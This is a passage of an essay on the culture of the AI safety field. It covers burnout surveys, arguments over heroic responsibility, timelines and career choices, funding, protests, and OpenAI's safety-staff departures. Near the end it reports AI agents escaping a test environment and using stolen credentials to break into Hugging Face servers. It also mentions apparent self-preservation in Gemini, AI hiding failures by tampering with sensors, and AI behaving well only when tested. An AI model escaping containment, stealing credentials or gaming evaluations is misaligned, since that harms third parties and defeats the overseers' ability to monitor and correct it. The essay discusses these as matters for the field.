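| Switching off from work | 68% | 78% of 6,320 doctoral students ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
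| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% of 302 doctoral students often had such thoughts |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% of 222 doctoral researchers were severely lonely, during the pandemic |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered leaving or cutting back | 51% of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers had considered leaving over their mental health |

These surveys used different questions, so a ten-point difference in either direction means little. Still, they give no sign that AI safety workers are very different from other groups. In the 2026 survey, 59% also reported some burnout, 56% guilt and 54% anxiety or worry.

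Someone objected that young academics are a poor comparison because they are known to be unhappy, with low pay and too few jobs. AI safety has plenty of money, so if its workers are just as stressed, the subject itself may be the cause. Kelly Bene answered that money for the field doesn't mean security for the people in it. In a dataset of 647 former fellows, more than a fifth had done more than one fellowship. Five months after MATS's extension programme, about a third of the 18 people it followed were doing independent research and 17% were unemployed. A postdoctoral job usually lasts a year or more, while a fellowship may last three months, and then the fellow starts applying again. This explanation fits newcomers well but can't explain much of the stress of a permanent employee at Google DeepMind. Nobody has published figures that separate the two groups.

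The survey's response rate is also unknown, because nobody knows how many people saw the open invitation. People who were struggling had more reason to answer, though those who had burned out and left the community may never have seen it. Some respondents worked on animal welfare and other causes. Even in a random sample of about 80 people, a figure of 45% could easily be off by 11 percentage points in either direction. The survey focused on difficulties, so it can't show whether the same people love their jobs. *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results* reports an earlier survey with 352 responses, but that survey was designed to explore the experiences of effective altruists who struggle with their mental health, not to measure how common such problems are.

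Nobody can say with confidence that professional life is healthier, because there is no similar survey of the early circle. The accounts from 2017 describe psychosis, while the 2026 survey describes people who can't stop thinking about work. That difference may not reflect an improvement, because the accounts cover the worst cases that one participant remembered, while the survey covers an ordinary group of volunteers. An anonymous questionnaire is also unlikely to reach anyone in hospital.

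### Colleagues, housemates and friends

Most of Taylor's social life was inside the community, including one of her most important friendships, with a housemate. She and others grew distant from family and old friends who didn't understand why the work mattered so much. Salaries have changed this less than one might expect. Someone who spent the summer of 2026 on a residency at Constellation, the research centre in Berkeley, described working, living and eating lunch with AI safety people, then going to an AI safety event in the evening. Another participant, who arrived with good connections and was fairly sure of making a career in the field, burned out quickly, seemingly not because of the hours, and moved back towards a more conventional path. This person already found it hard to separate work from the rest of life, and in Berkeley the conversation at home was also about AI.

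A senior programme manager had a similar theory about why people burned out even when their hours weren't especially long. If your work might help prevent extinction, you always have another reason to keep going, so an evening off is hard to justify. Many people enter the field before they have learned how hard they can work or what they are good at. Several residents also found that senior people were excellent in an emergency but unreliable about routine matters, such as telling junior colleagues what they expected of them.

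Living this way has advantages. Friends who understand an unusual career make it less lonely, and people who see each other every day find it easier to start projects together. Someone who cares about AI risk but lives far from San Francisco may have nobody nearby who takes the worry seriously. The danger is in having nothing else, because a person who loses a job in such a circle, or loses faith in the work, may also have to look for new friends and a new home. Taylor's colleague, who kept up with family and the dancers, had other people to turn to. That is only one case, and perhaps people who cope well find it easier to keep their old friends.

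The person who described that summer at Constellation wasn't sure how widespread these problems were. They planned to find out by interviewing people who work in AI safety and, where possible, some of their relatives, partners, friends and former colleagues. Relatives may be especially useful because they can remember what someone was like before working in AI safety.

### Is it still a sacrifice?

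In an online debate about whether alignment researchers are heroes, one participant argued that most no longer are, because a hero makes a sacrifice for what is right, or at least takes a serious risk of having to. In the participant's view, a young person who goes into alignment now gives up very little, because AI is booming, the work is at the front of an important technology, and it brings high status among effective altruists and rationalists. The participant meant this kindly, adding that the work could be just as important without the heroism and that people might be less stressed if they stopped treating their lives as an epic drama.

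This is plainly true of researchers at the big AI companies, who earn far more than most people ever will. It's less true of someone who moves from one three-month fellowship to the next, or of a mid-career lawyer or security expert who may have to leave a good job and move a family to another city. Some students drop out of university for the work, or do just enough to stay enrolled while they run an AI safety group.

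A high salary makes people's motives harder to see, though it doesn't prove that they came for the money. Surgeons are well paid, and many of them care deeply about their patients. When Taylor turned down Google for MIRI, her choice was good evidence that she cared about the problem, or at least about the people working on it. A researcher who accepts several hundred thousand dollars from Anthropic might have the same motives, or might simply have taken the best offer.

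People with ordinary motives may well be easier to work with and less likely to break down, since they can stop work for the day without feeling that they have let humanity down. They may also be quicker to leave. Nobody knows how many people in the field have ordinary motives, because it has been growing for years and hardly anyone has had to choose between the mission and a good income. It will be much easier to tell if money runs short and more people face that choice.

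## Urgency and the willingness to act

Someone who says that AI safety has lost its urgency may mean that people in the field no longer believe time is short, that they believe it but don't feel alarmed, or that they aren't willing to move quickly or give anything up because of it. A person can have the belief, the alarm or the willingness to act without the other two.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has all three. In November 2026 his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, concluded that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Because the group thought the subject was urgent, it published this five days after the report that most changed its view, accepting that the modelling might contain errors. Kokotajlo wrote that he felt fear, sadness and anger, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article.

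Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours also thinks time may be short, but he tries not to dwell on the fear. He told Qureshi he was shocked in February 2026 when some of the forecasters he trusts most gave a 10% chance that AI would take over AI research that year. He called the situation scary, but said he sometimes feels grateful to play any part in it.

Alarm can also take the place of action. One organiser at PauseAI US, which protests for a pause in AI development, used to refuse to live normally, half-consciously hoping that worrying was a way to fight the danger. People also sometimes devote their lives to causes they expect to take generations. kuhanj, who has spent years helping to build effective altruist student groups, has quoted a meditation teacher as saying that the campaign against slavery took sixty to eighty years, so some of the people who started it never saw it succeed.

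### A complaint about lost ambition

In 2025 kuhanj gave a talk to organisers of university effective altruism groups and posted it on the EA Forum. The speaker argued that effective altruists work out how to do the most good with the generosity people already have, but rarely ask how people could become more generous. Sending a few dozen more people to MATS, the speaker said, wouldn't be enough to change the world's direction. The speaker also thought that measuring everything and thinking at the margin had made the movement timid and slow, and that it lacked "pants-on-fire urgency". Nobody has the job of correcting society's course, so the speaker wanted effective altruists to treat it as theirs, and read out Harry's speech to Hermione to explain what that meant.

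The talk also drew on *Strangers Drowning*, Larissa MacFarquhar's book about people who go to extremes to help others. MacFarquhar observes that in wartime people expect sacrifices of each other that would look fanatical in peacetime, and that for the people she describes "it is always wartime". The speaker wanted the students to act faster and sacrifice more, but with less distress. The second half of the talk was about acting from compassion and enjoyment, because guilt and fear wear people out.

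The speaker said that the people behind FTX had acted unethically and recklessly and had done unbelievable damage, but that they had also been ambitious on the scale of the whole world and had got things done. In the speaker's view, the movement had reacted to FTX's collapse by becoming too afraid of making mistakes and not worried enough about the good it was failing to do. The speaker wanted the movement to recover its ambition while keeping firm limits, including a commitment to non-violence.

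Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind drew the opposite lesson. He wrote in a reply in *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies* that FTX was exactly why he didn't want to encourage heroic responsibility, although he often takes on that mindset himself. He thought the mindset's record was quite bad even leaving FTX aside.

FTX isn't strong enough evidence for either the speaker or Shah. A jury convicted its founder of fraud, which many people commit without trying to save the world. A firm rule against taking customers' money would have prevented the disaster however ambitious he was, which supports the speaker. But someone who believes that everything depends on him has more reason to talk himself out of such a rule, which supports Shah. It's also unclear how far the complaint about timidity applies to AI safety. The largest funder's yearly commitments have grown about sixfold since 2024, but a foundation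 can spend more money without anyone taking a personal risk.

### A hundred people and one problem

Shah illustrated his main objection with arithmetic. If a hundred people each solve 1% of a problem, together they solve all of it. But if each feels responsible for the whole problem, each may try to solve all of it and manage only 0.01%, which adds up to 1%. Shah added that in practice he would expect many of these people to make things worse.

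The example assumes that trying to do everything makes a person a hundred times less productive. Shah probably meant the number only as an illustration, but the result depends on it. If the heroes were half as productive as the specialists, and didn't duplicate each other's work, they would solve 50%.

The example also assumes that the specialists divide the problem perfectly. Suppose the problem has a hundred equal parts and each of a hundred people picks one at random. The chance that any one person misses a particular part is 99%, so the chance that all hundred miss it is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. On average, 37 parts have nobody working on them, while others have two or three people doing the same thing. If five of the hundred instead directed the other 95 to parts that nobody had taken, only five parts would be left uncovered.

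| How the hundred people work | Share of the problem they solve |
|---|---|
| Each does a different part | 100% |
| Five look for gaps and 95 fill different parts | 95% |
| Each picks a part at random | About 63% |
| Each tries to solve everything | 1% |

Even the uncoordinated specialists do far better than Shah's heroes, so the gaps they leave aren't enough to justify heroic responsibility. How much the gaps matter depends on the problem. Jay Bailey, another member of the community, compares building a wall, where every block helps, with building a bridge, which is useless until it's finished. Solving 63% of AI safety is a great achievement if the problem is like a wall. If it's like a bridge, the specialists have failed almost as completely as the heroes, and the most useful person is whoever notices the missing section.

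Real newcomers choose parts that have funding, mentors and prestige, which probably leaves larger gaps than choosing at random would. For example, the field is training several times as many people for research as for other work. If nobody's job is to look for the missing parts, it takes someone who feels responsible for the whole to do it. But that person doesn't have to do what the people in Shah's example do and attempt the whole alone.

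### The rest of the disagreement

Shah thinks heroic responsibility encourages several other mistakes. People leave useful jobs because they can't see how the job will solve everything. They feel rushed and cut corners that turn out to matter. They undervalue management and maintenance because it's easier to tell a story in which a piece of research saves the world. They also persuade themselves that a plan is worth trying if it has even a 1% chance of success, when the real chance is 0.0001%, and this error can make a terrible bet look excellent.

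Shah acknowledged that these are all errors of judgement, and that someone with good enough judgement could take heroic responsibility without making them. He doubted that people have such good judgement, so he advised effective altruists to lean towards the normal way of doing things.

kuhanj replied that people do far more harm by taking too little responsibility. Billionaires who could reduce poverty and don't are one example, and most people who never question how society treats animals are another. This harm is harder to see because it comes from things that nobody did. kuhanj had also never heard of anyone leaving a useful job because it wouldn't solve everything. Surprisingly, kuhanj didn't feel much attachment to heroic responsibility and disliked the claim that everything is your fault. So the person recommending the idea didn't much feel it, while the critic often did.

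According to kuhanj, the disagreement depends on how well the future will probably go if people carry on as normal, and on how easy it is to do good compared with causing harm. kuhanj was pessimistic about the future but thought that ordinary good deeds usually help. That second belief is doubtful in AI safety. It's fairly clear that feeding a hungry person helps, but experts disagree about whether some kinds of safety research make AI more dangerous, so someone who acts quickly in this field is more likely to do damage without noticing.

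The two ended up closer than they began. Shah agreed that the world would be better if more people thought like effective altruists, and said his advice was only for those who already do. kuhanj accepted that heroic responsibility could lead such people to go overboard, but thought that most people who call themselves effective altruists don't put much weight on impact when they choose jobs or donate. Neither had counted cases, so their disagreement about the record rests on impressions. Their advice is compatible if it goes to the right people. A comfortable student who has never considered giving anything up might benefit from the talk, while someone like Jessica Taylor in 2017 needed Shah's advice.

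### A doctorate, a fellowship or three months

Believing that time is short should affect how long people spend training. In the November forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

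The table shows when people on different routes would start a job in AI safety, assuming that a job search after a fellowship takes three months and that a doctorate begins in autumn 2027.

| Route | When the job starts |
|---|---|
| Leave a job in December 2026 and find one within three months | March 2027 |
| Twelve weeks at MATS from January 2027, then a job search | About July 2027 |
| The same, with a MATS extension of 6 to 12 months | January to July 2028 |
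| A doctorate lasting three to seven years | 2030 to 2034 |

If the forecast is right, even the fellow who takes the extension may arrive too late to do the research that human beginners do now. The definition only compares a company of AIs with a company of humans, so human researchers might still add something alongside AIs. Jobs that depend on persuading politicians or running an office might also last longer. But the profession could be unrecognisable by the time a doctoral student graduates.

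Newcomers get conflicting advice about whether to do a PhD. *Policy career planning in the age of imminent* argues that nearly all career advice assumes you will work in much the same world you trained for, and that this assumption no longer holds for a six-year doctorate. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* recommends going straight into a job if you mainly want skills or credibility, because in machine learning and AI safety, showing good work counts for more than having a degree. By contrast, *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* says that the right choice depends much more on the person than on when advanced AI arrives, and warns against planning around anyone's median estimate of that date.

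A rough calculation shows when that last piece of advice works. Suppose a student thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will take over research before she finishes her doctorate, making it worthless. To be better than taking a job now, which would be equally useful in all cases, the doctorate has to make her at least two and a half times as useful in the other 40% of cases. That is plausible for someone who is well suited to research and would hate the available jobs. If she thinks the chance is 90%, the doctorate has to make her ten times as useful, which is much less plausible. It doesn't have to help her as much if she is willing to leave early and chooses a supervisor who will let her do safety research from the start.

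80,000 Hours tells people that the quicker routes are more open than they think. Todd described three possible futures to Qureshi, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and said that people without a background in AI can get into communications, operations or policy in a couple of months. One of the charity's advisers, who has spoken to hundreds of people hoping to work on AI risk, thinks that driven people from many backgrounds can make the change in three months. *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy* describes someone who expected in summer 2023 to need years of preparation, but got a policy job three months after leaving software. The writer acknowledges that the story may not generalise, and jobs may be harder to find now that many more people are applying.

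The forecasts have moved too quickly for anyone to plan a career around them. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. METR then estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

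A student who chose a two-year course in August because of these forecasts might already regret it. Someone who skipped university in 2000 because Yudkowsky aimed to finish his seed AI by 2010 would have regretted that for longer. His date was a target for a project that had barely begun, while the 2026 forecast extrapolates from measurements of AI that is already speeding up research, so the old failure is weak evidence about whether the new forecast is right. It's still a good reason not to spend all your savings or drop out of a degree you could finish in a few months.

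### Working against bad odds

Some people respond to short timelines by concluding that it is already too late. On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced a new MIRI strategy, "Death with Dignity", in a LessWrong post. He wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard, so people should help it die with a little more dignity. When an imaginary reader asked whether this was an April Fools' joke, he answered that of course it was, or rather that it was a preview of what he might have to say later.

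Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so each doubling of the odds counts as one point. Raising humanity's chances from 0.1% to 0.2% is worth about one point, and so is raising them from 50% to 67%, which takes the odds from 1:1 to 2:1. The second improvement saves more than 160 times as many lives in expectation. His measure therefore gives people a reason to be proud of work that will almost certainly not be enough.

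This is closer to career advice than it looks, because someone earning dignity points, like the programmer comparing three jobs, can do well even if everyone dies. Yudkowsky also told readers not to run through the streets wailing, and not to back a wild scheme and pretend it would work just because everyone would otherwise die. He was as sure as anyone that the danger was extreme, but he didn't think this justified panic or recklessness.

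The organiser at PauseAI US came to a similar view about panic but is less sure of defeat. Protests need a lot of cooperation and start small, which frustrates some volunteers, who would rather post a video and hope it goes viral. They accuse the organiser of not taking the danger seriously because the group's strategy covers three to six years. The organiser thinks they are mistaking a feeling of urgency for seriousness, and that this makes them drift from one short-lived project to another. Some tell themselves they only have to keep going for three years, by which time they will have won or died, and become so exhausted that dying starts to appeal to them. The organiser wants people to settle in for a long war and live good lives while they fight it.

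A commenter asked whether this meant that nobody should work on the possibility that AI arrives soonest. The organiser replied by asking whether people were really working on it, or just panicking and talking themselves out of anything that takes time. That is a good answer to somebody who only worries, but a weaker one to the November forecast, because a six-year campaign that begins now ends in 2032. The organiser expects the campaign to bring benefits along the way, and if the forecast is right, most of the campaign's value will have to come from those benefits.

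### Heroes to fill the gaps

In 2026 a co-organiser of the Sydney AI Safety Fellowship proposed a compromise called "Path to Victory". It assumes that no central authority will ever draw up a plan for AI safety and hand out the tasks, and that only a few people can take heroic responsibility for the whole problem. Under the proposal, everyone else would choose one thing they can do well and produce results that others can build on. Those few would look at what everybody has produced, find what is missing, and try to assemble a plan that works.

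This resembles the arrangement with five people looking for gaps and fits what effective altruists had already said about responsibility. According to *Three intuitions about effective altruism* (2022), a community can be "the adults in the room" without each member feeling responsible for the world. Crossman makes a related point in Secular Solstice's *Does Somebody Have To*. In a community of people who care, you can ask for help and get it, and some of them will be clerks in the office that pays for the important work.

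The arrangement depends on the specialists being honest about what they haven't done. Suppose a team says it is working on detecting deception in AI systems, but its methods work only on small models. A hero who reads the team's website may assume that deception is being handled and move on. The gap is then worse than if nobody had worked on the subject, because nobody is looking for it any more.

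The co-organiser published the proposal with criticisms written by an AI chatbot. One convincing criticism is that asking people to be candid won't be enough. Organisations win money and respect by seeming to have things under control, so somebody independent needs to check whether they do. Another is that the plan flatters anyone who would like to be one of the few. Nobody appoints these people, so the role may go to those most confident that they deserve it. The co-organiser had more sympathy for a simpler objection, that this would have been a great plan in 2022.

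### Protest

Some people have stopped looking for a place in the profession, or never wanted one. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London. Trazzi wanted the head of DeepMind to say publicly that the company would stop releasing more powerful models if its rivals did too. Some employees of AI companies say they would support a similar conditional pause. Neither company met the strikers' demands during the protests.

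A hunger strike involves great hardship but requires no credentials, references or fellowship. A newcomer who hopes to be hired by DeepMind is unlikely to hold one outside its offices. Protesters can therefore make demands that people inside the profession may believe in but hesitate to make. The strikers' willingness to suffer is good evidence that they were sincere, but it isn't evidence of whether a pause would work.

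The 2025 talk offered some historical support for protest, including an estimate that non-violent resistance played a critical role in 50 of 67 transitions from authoritarian rule between 1966 and 1999. Those movements often had huge numbers of supporters, while a company can easily ignore three hunger strikers. The PauseAI US organiser's patient recruiting is meant to build those numbers. Each person has to do much less than a hunger striker, but the approach needs many more people and several years to work.

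## Who decides what is worth working on

The hunger strikers decided for themselves what to demand. Most people who enter AI safety now choose from options that somebody else drew up, such as a list of career paths, a mentor's projects or a manager's plans. But choosing what to work on is only one kind of independence. People can also think for themselves about what to believe and whether to say publicly that their employer is wrong. A researcher at OpenAI may have worked out her own view of the danger, yet work on a project her manager chose and keep her doubts private, while a protester who answers to nobody may have taken every belief about AI from one book.

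### Where beliefs come from

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examines how people in AI safety come to share their beliefs. According to Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where several of them worked, they were also studying the working practices of alignment researchers.

Their paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds online forums about AI, and decides to make a career of reducing its risks. The student takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the same forums in the evenings. Eventually the student notices that the community that influenced these decisions also influences how companies, universities and governments think about AI.

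Ahmed and colleagues call this an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They analysed four channels through which it develops and spreads its ideas. Forums and career advisers introduce newcomers to the arguments, and the advisers suggest jobs that follow from them. Forecasters supply dates and probabilities that others plan around. Researchers write papers, and prize competitions pay people to answer questions the organisers chose. Members then take jobs in industry, academia and policy, and carry the ideas with them. Coefficient Giving's survey is consistent with this account, since people named university groups and 80,000 Hours most often as influences.

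One reader complained that the paper's introduction described a lot without making its main point clear. A more serious objection is that the origin of a belief doesn't show whether it is true. Climate scientists also share training, journals and conferences, and they are right about the climate. An analysis of forums and prizes can show where newcomers meet the same ideas, but not how many accept them without checking.

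When many people hold a belief, where they got it affects how much others should learn from their agreement. Suppose anyone who works out a date for human-level AI is typically wrong by ten years, in either direction. If 100 people do this separately, the average of their answers is typically wrong by only one year, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of separate estimates. If they instead each copy one of four forecasters, in equal numbers, the average is typically wrong by five years. An outsider who hears 100 people agree can't easily tell whether they worked out their answers separately or copied them.

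Ahmed and colleagues may also make the community sound more united than it is. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted, to some degree, the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly disagreed with it. McLean found more opposition to the traditional views than expected. Yet when McLean asked what mistakes the field had made, one common answer was "not enough independent thought."

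These interviews are weak evidence about how much people defer to the conclusions of others who seem to know better. McLean chose the experts partly because their opinions differed, and asked them to answer from their own understanding of the world. Nobody from MIRI took part. A survey of people in their first year in the field, without that instruction, would be better evidence.

Deferring to experts is often sensible for an individual. A newcomer who disagrees with the best forecasters about when AI will arrive is probably wrong. But if every newcomer defers, nobody is left who is likely to spot a mistake that the forecasters all share. Newcomers can reduce this problem by planning around the experts' view while telling people what they would have concluded on their own.

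The early circle deferred too, and to fewer people. Yudkowsky and Hanson had each worked out a position, but many of their readers learned about the danger from Yudkowsky's essays and had little else to compare them with. Jaan Tallinn donated to the Singularity Institute while knowing little about its research. In 2017 MIRI's researchers had to trust their leaders about which facts were too dangerous to discuss. When MIRI later gave up hope of solving alignment, many people who had relied on it for its mathematical approach concluded that the whole approach was doomed, according to one LessWrong commenter who still thought it essential.

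The founders thought more independently than most newcomers do now, but their followers probably didn't. In 2009, a reader could email the founders and argue with them, which is harder in 2026, when the field has more than a thousand people. But readers can now find informed people who disagree with almost any view, some of whom work in the field.

### The streetlight

Someone with independent beliefs may still end up working on whatever gets funded. In December 2024 John Wentworth, who later wrote the LessWrong post explaining heroic responsibility, published *The Field of AI Alignment*, a gloomy account of how this happens. It compares most AI safety researchers to a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that's where he can see.

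Wentworth imagines two diligent, honest new researchers, Alice and Bob, who join a programme such as MATS. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when it could fool the people checking. After a few months she understands why this is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate between AI systems. He has some small results and feels that he is making progress, so he keeps going, and funders keep paying him.

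Over a few years this can change a whole field. Suppose 100 people start, half on a hard problem and half on an easy one. Each year, 80% of those on the easy problem have enough results to continue, but only 20% of those on the hard one do. After three years, about 26 people are left on the easy problem and, on average, 0.4 on the hard one, even if nobody decided that the easy problem mattered more. The result would be the same if the easy problem were the right one to work on, which Wentworth accepts is possible, so a problem's popularity doesn't show how much it matters.

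Fellowships probably add to the effect. A mentor who has a fellow for twelve weeks has good reason to offer a project the fellow can finish. The technical part of MATS's selection formula favours engineers, who can build an experiment quickly. A finished paper also helps with the fellow's next application.

Wentworth thought that researchers also avoid hard problems without pressure from funders. His third character, Carol, realises that an AI able to tamper with its sensors could hide its own failures, so the usual method of trying something, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it would fail. She wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on the sensors, sees no way to begin, and turns to something easier. Afterwards she justifies the switch, perhaps by saying that her work will help with today's AI, which will help with the rest.

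Company leaders may select ideas in a similar way. Wentworth describes a chief executive who wants to win the race to AGI and consults two safety experts. One says that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. The other has a theory that can allow for racing if it is interpreted loosely. The executive adopts the second theory, and the company's version soon allows more racing than the expert ever did. This could happen even if the executive is sincerely worried about safety.

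Wentworth blamed effective altruist student groups for recruiting fairly typical science students, who in his view weren't skilled enough to make progress on the hardest problems. He wanted people with roughly the ability of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, and thought they should form a community mostly separate from the existing field. These recruits resemble Muehlhauser's superhero mathematicians, except that the standard is ability in physics rather than the Olympiad.

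### Replies to Wentworth

Reviewers on LessWrong later disagreed about the essay. One wrote that Wentworth was wrong about checkable facts, including the technical background of MATS fellows. The reviewer also thought that much of what Wentworth called searching under the streetlight was a correct decision to work where progress was possible. Career advisers make the same decision when they count tractability in a problem's favour. Another reviewer disliked the habit of attributing disagreement to the other side's mental failings. The researcher Leo Gao had pointed out that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, while a few people still do good work.

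Wentworth had praised ILIAD, a theory conference, and one of its organisers was flattered but uneasy that it was being pulled into a culture war over alignment. The organiser shared some of Wentworth's concerns but thought that debate and other ways of supervising AI were vitally important, and that alarming demonstrations probably influenced policy more than deep theory did. A more sympathetic reviewer found the story about Carol insightful, but thought that people with well-developed taste could do excellent work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the whole problem.

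Wentworth's account of Alice and Bob still mostly holds, because it depends on how funding works rather than on anyone's intelligence. His remedy is much less convincing, because he based his view of physicists on people he had met, and a talented physicist with a grant to renew would face the same pressure as Alice. Longer-term funding, or funders willing to pay for a clear explanation of why an approach failed, would address that pressure more directly.

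The best case against him is that people who work alone on untestable problems may never find out that they are wrong. DeepMind investigated the Gemini model's apparent self-preservation and traced it to ambiguous instructions, but a theorist with only the transcript might have taken it as proof of a theory. The METR researcher Daniel Filan told McLean that many people used to expect the first general AI to resemble AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and now expect it to resemble a language model. Researchers who build an experiment around the wrong kind of AI will at least notice when the technology changes.

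But experiments can't reveal every mistake. If a future AI behaves well because it knows that people are testing it, a good result could make researchers more confident in a method that doesn't work. Colleagues can miss mistakes too, since they are unlikely to question an assumption they all share. Yudkowsky didn't need an experiment to discover the biggest error in his plan of 2000, which was to assume that a superhuman machine would be moral by default. So how much of Wentworth's complaint to accept depends mostly on whether dangerous failures will show up in weaker systems first.

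In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information for a task. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI later replayed the incident with new monitoring software, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. Monitoring is a good example of the tractable work that Wentworth's critics defend, and it would have been useful here, although an incident is easier to catch when the software's designers already know about it.

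### A few funders

The Singularity Institute got between a third and a half of its income from Peter Thiel in the year before Karnofsky interviewed its staff. Coefficient Giving now provides more than half of the philanthropic money Manifund counted for the whole field. By this measure, AI safety depends on its largest donor at least as much as the Institute did, although the figure leaves out a great deal of research that AI companies pay for.

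Having one main funder makes it harder to get support for an unusual idea. Suppose an excellent but strange proposal has a 50% chance of convincing any given funder. Half of such proposals would fail if there were one funder, but only one in sixteen would fail if there were four who judged independently.

Having more funders also creates more chances to make a bad grant. If each funder independently has a 10% chance of approving a harmful project, there is a 34% chance that at least one of four will approve it. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It matters in AI safety because people disagree about which projects do harm. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's request for outside opinions on disputed grants is a sensible response because it adds judgements without letting any adviser approve a grant alone.

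### Should ordinary people have a say?

Wentworth wanted more exceptional people, but Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in spring 2026, argues nearly the opposite. For years, it says, the field assumed that a small group of very clever people could save the world without anybody else's help or permission. The field kept public attention low, partly for fear of starting a race. That fear was reasonable, since Bostrom's book helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI. But lobbyists and populist politicians have since entered the public debate that the field avoided, and a political network backed by investors and AI executives reports raising more than $75 million.

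Part of the argument is about power. In March 2026 a protest outside Anthropic's office drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white, even though polls found that American voters viewed AI very negatively. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, told Transformer that Congress will pass AI laws regardless, and that whichever organised groups turn up will shape them. He would build a coalition around jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, because people already feel those concerns.

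Deciding what to work on also means deciding whose problems count. In one survey, women were more than twice as worried about AI as men, but few women hold technical jobs in the field. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and runs an eight-week fellowship for people who make online videos, asked how a group without people like him could know what would benefit him. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) considers the simple definition of AI safety as any research that aims to reduce harm from AI. It argues that this definition conflicts with how researchers and organisations in the field talk. Under that definition, someone who works on faked sexual images would belong to the field as much as someone who works on scheming by AI systems.

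Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, doubts that a popular movement would help. He thinks the field's main strengths are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could lose both. He also expects that a campaign covering every concern about AI would end up dropping extinction. The same survey supports him on this point, because every group it covered ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. McCoy would reply that this low ranking is a reason to seek allies.

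Both could be right about different decisions. A coalition may well be the only way to pass a strong law, and people who have lost work to AI know things about it that a researcher in Berkeley doesn't. But if the public chose the field's research, most of the field would probably stop working on extinction. Someone who feels responsible for preventing extinction can't accept that just because the public chose it, and the public has good reason to distrust a small group that thinks this way.

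### Leaving OpenAI in 2024

People inside AI companies have more to lose by speaking out than people who post on a forum. OpenAI has had the most public disputes. In 2023 it set up a Superalignment team and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The Next Web lists two more teams that OpenAI later closed, one in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned, and another in February 2026.

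Daniel Kokotajlo also left in 2024. OpenAI asked him to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and he stood to lose nearly $2 million of shares he had already earned if he refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he refused anyway, and that OpenAI backed down after journalists covered the story.

He told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish about the risks of AGI. Sam Altman had even rebuked Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company, according to a separate Fortune article (2024).

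In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because they mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and much of what worried the signatories was still legal.

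Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had also fired two researchers for allegedly leaking information. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov had spent time on the safety team. It wasn't clear what they had allegedly leaked. A similar dispute more than two years later became much more public.

### Three dismissals in 2026

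On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Balesni had also worked on the investigation and was trying to get several companies to promise not to build models whose reasoning nobody can monitor. Wang, a programme manager, helped lead the company's work on "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

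OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found breaches of clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to an Associated Press report on ABC News. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) adds that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct by all three but didn't disclose details.

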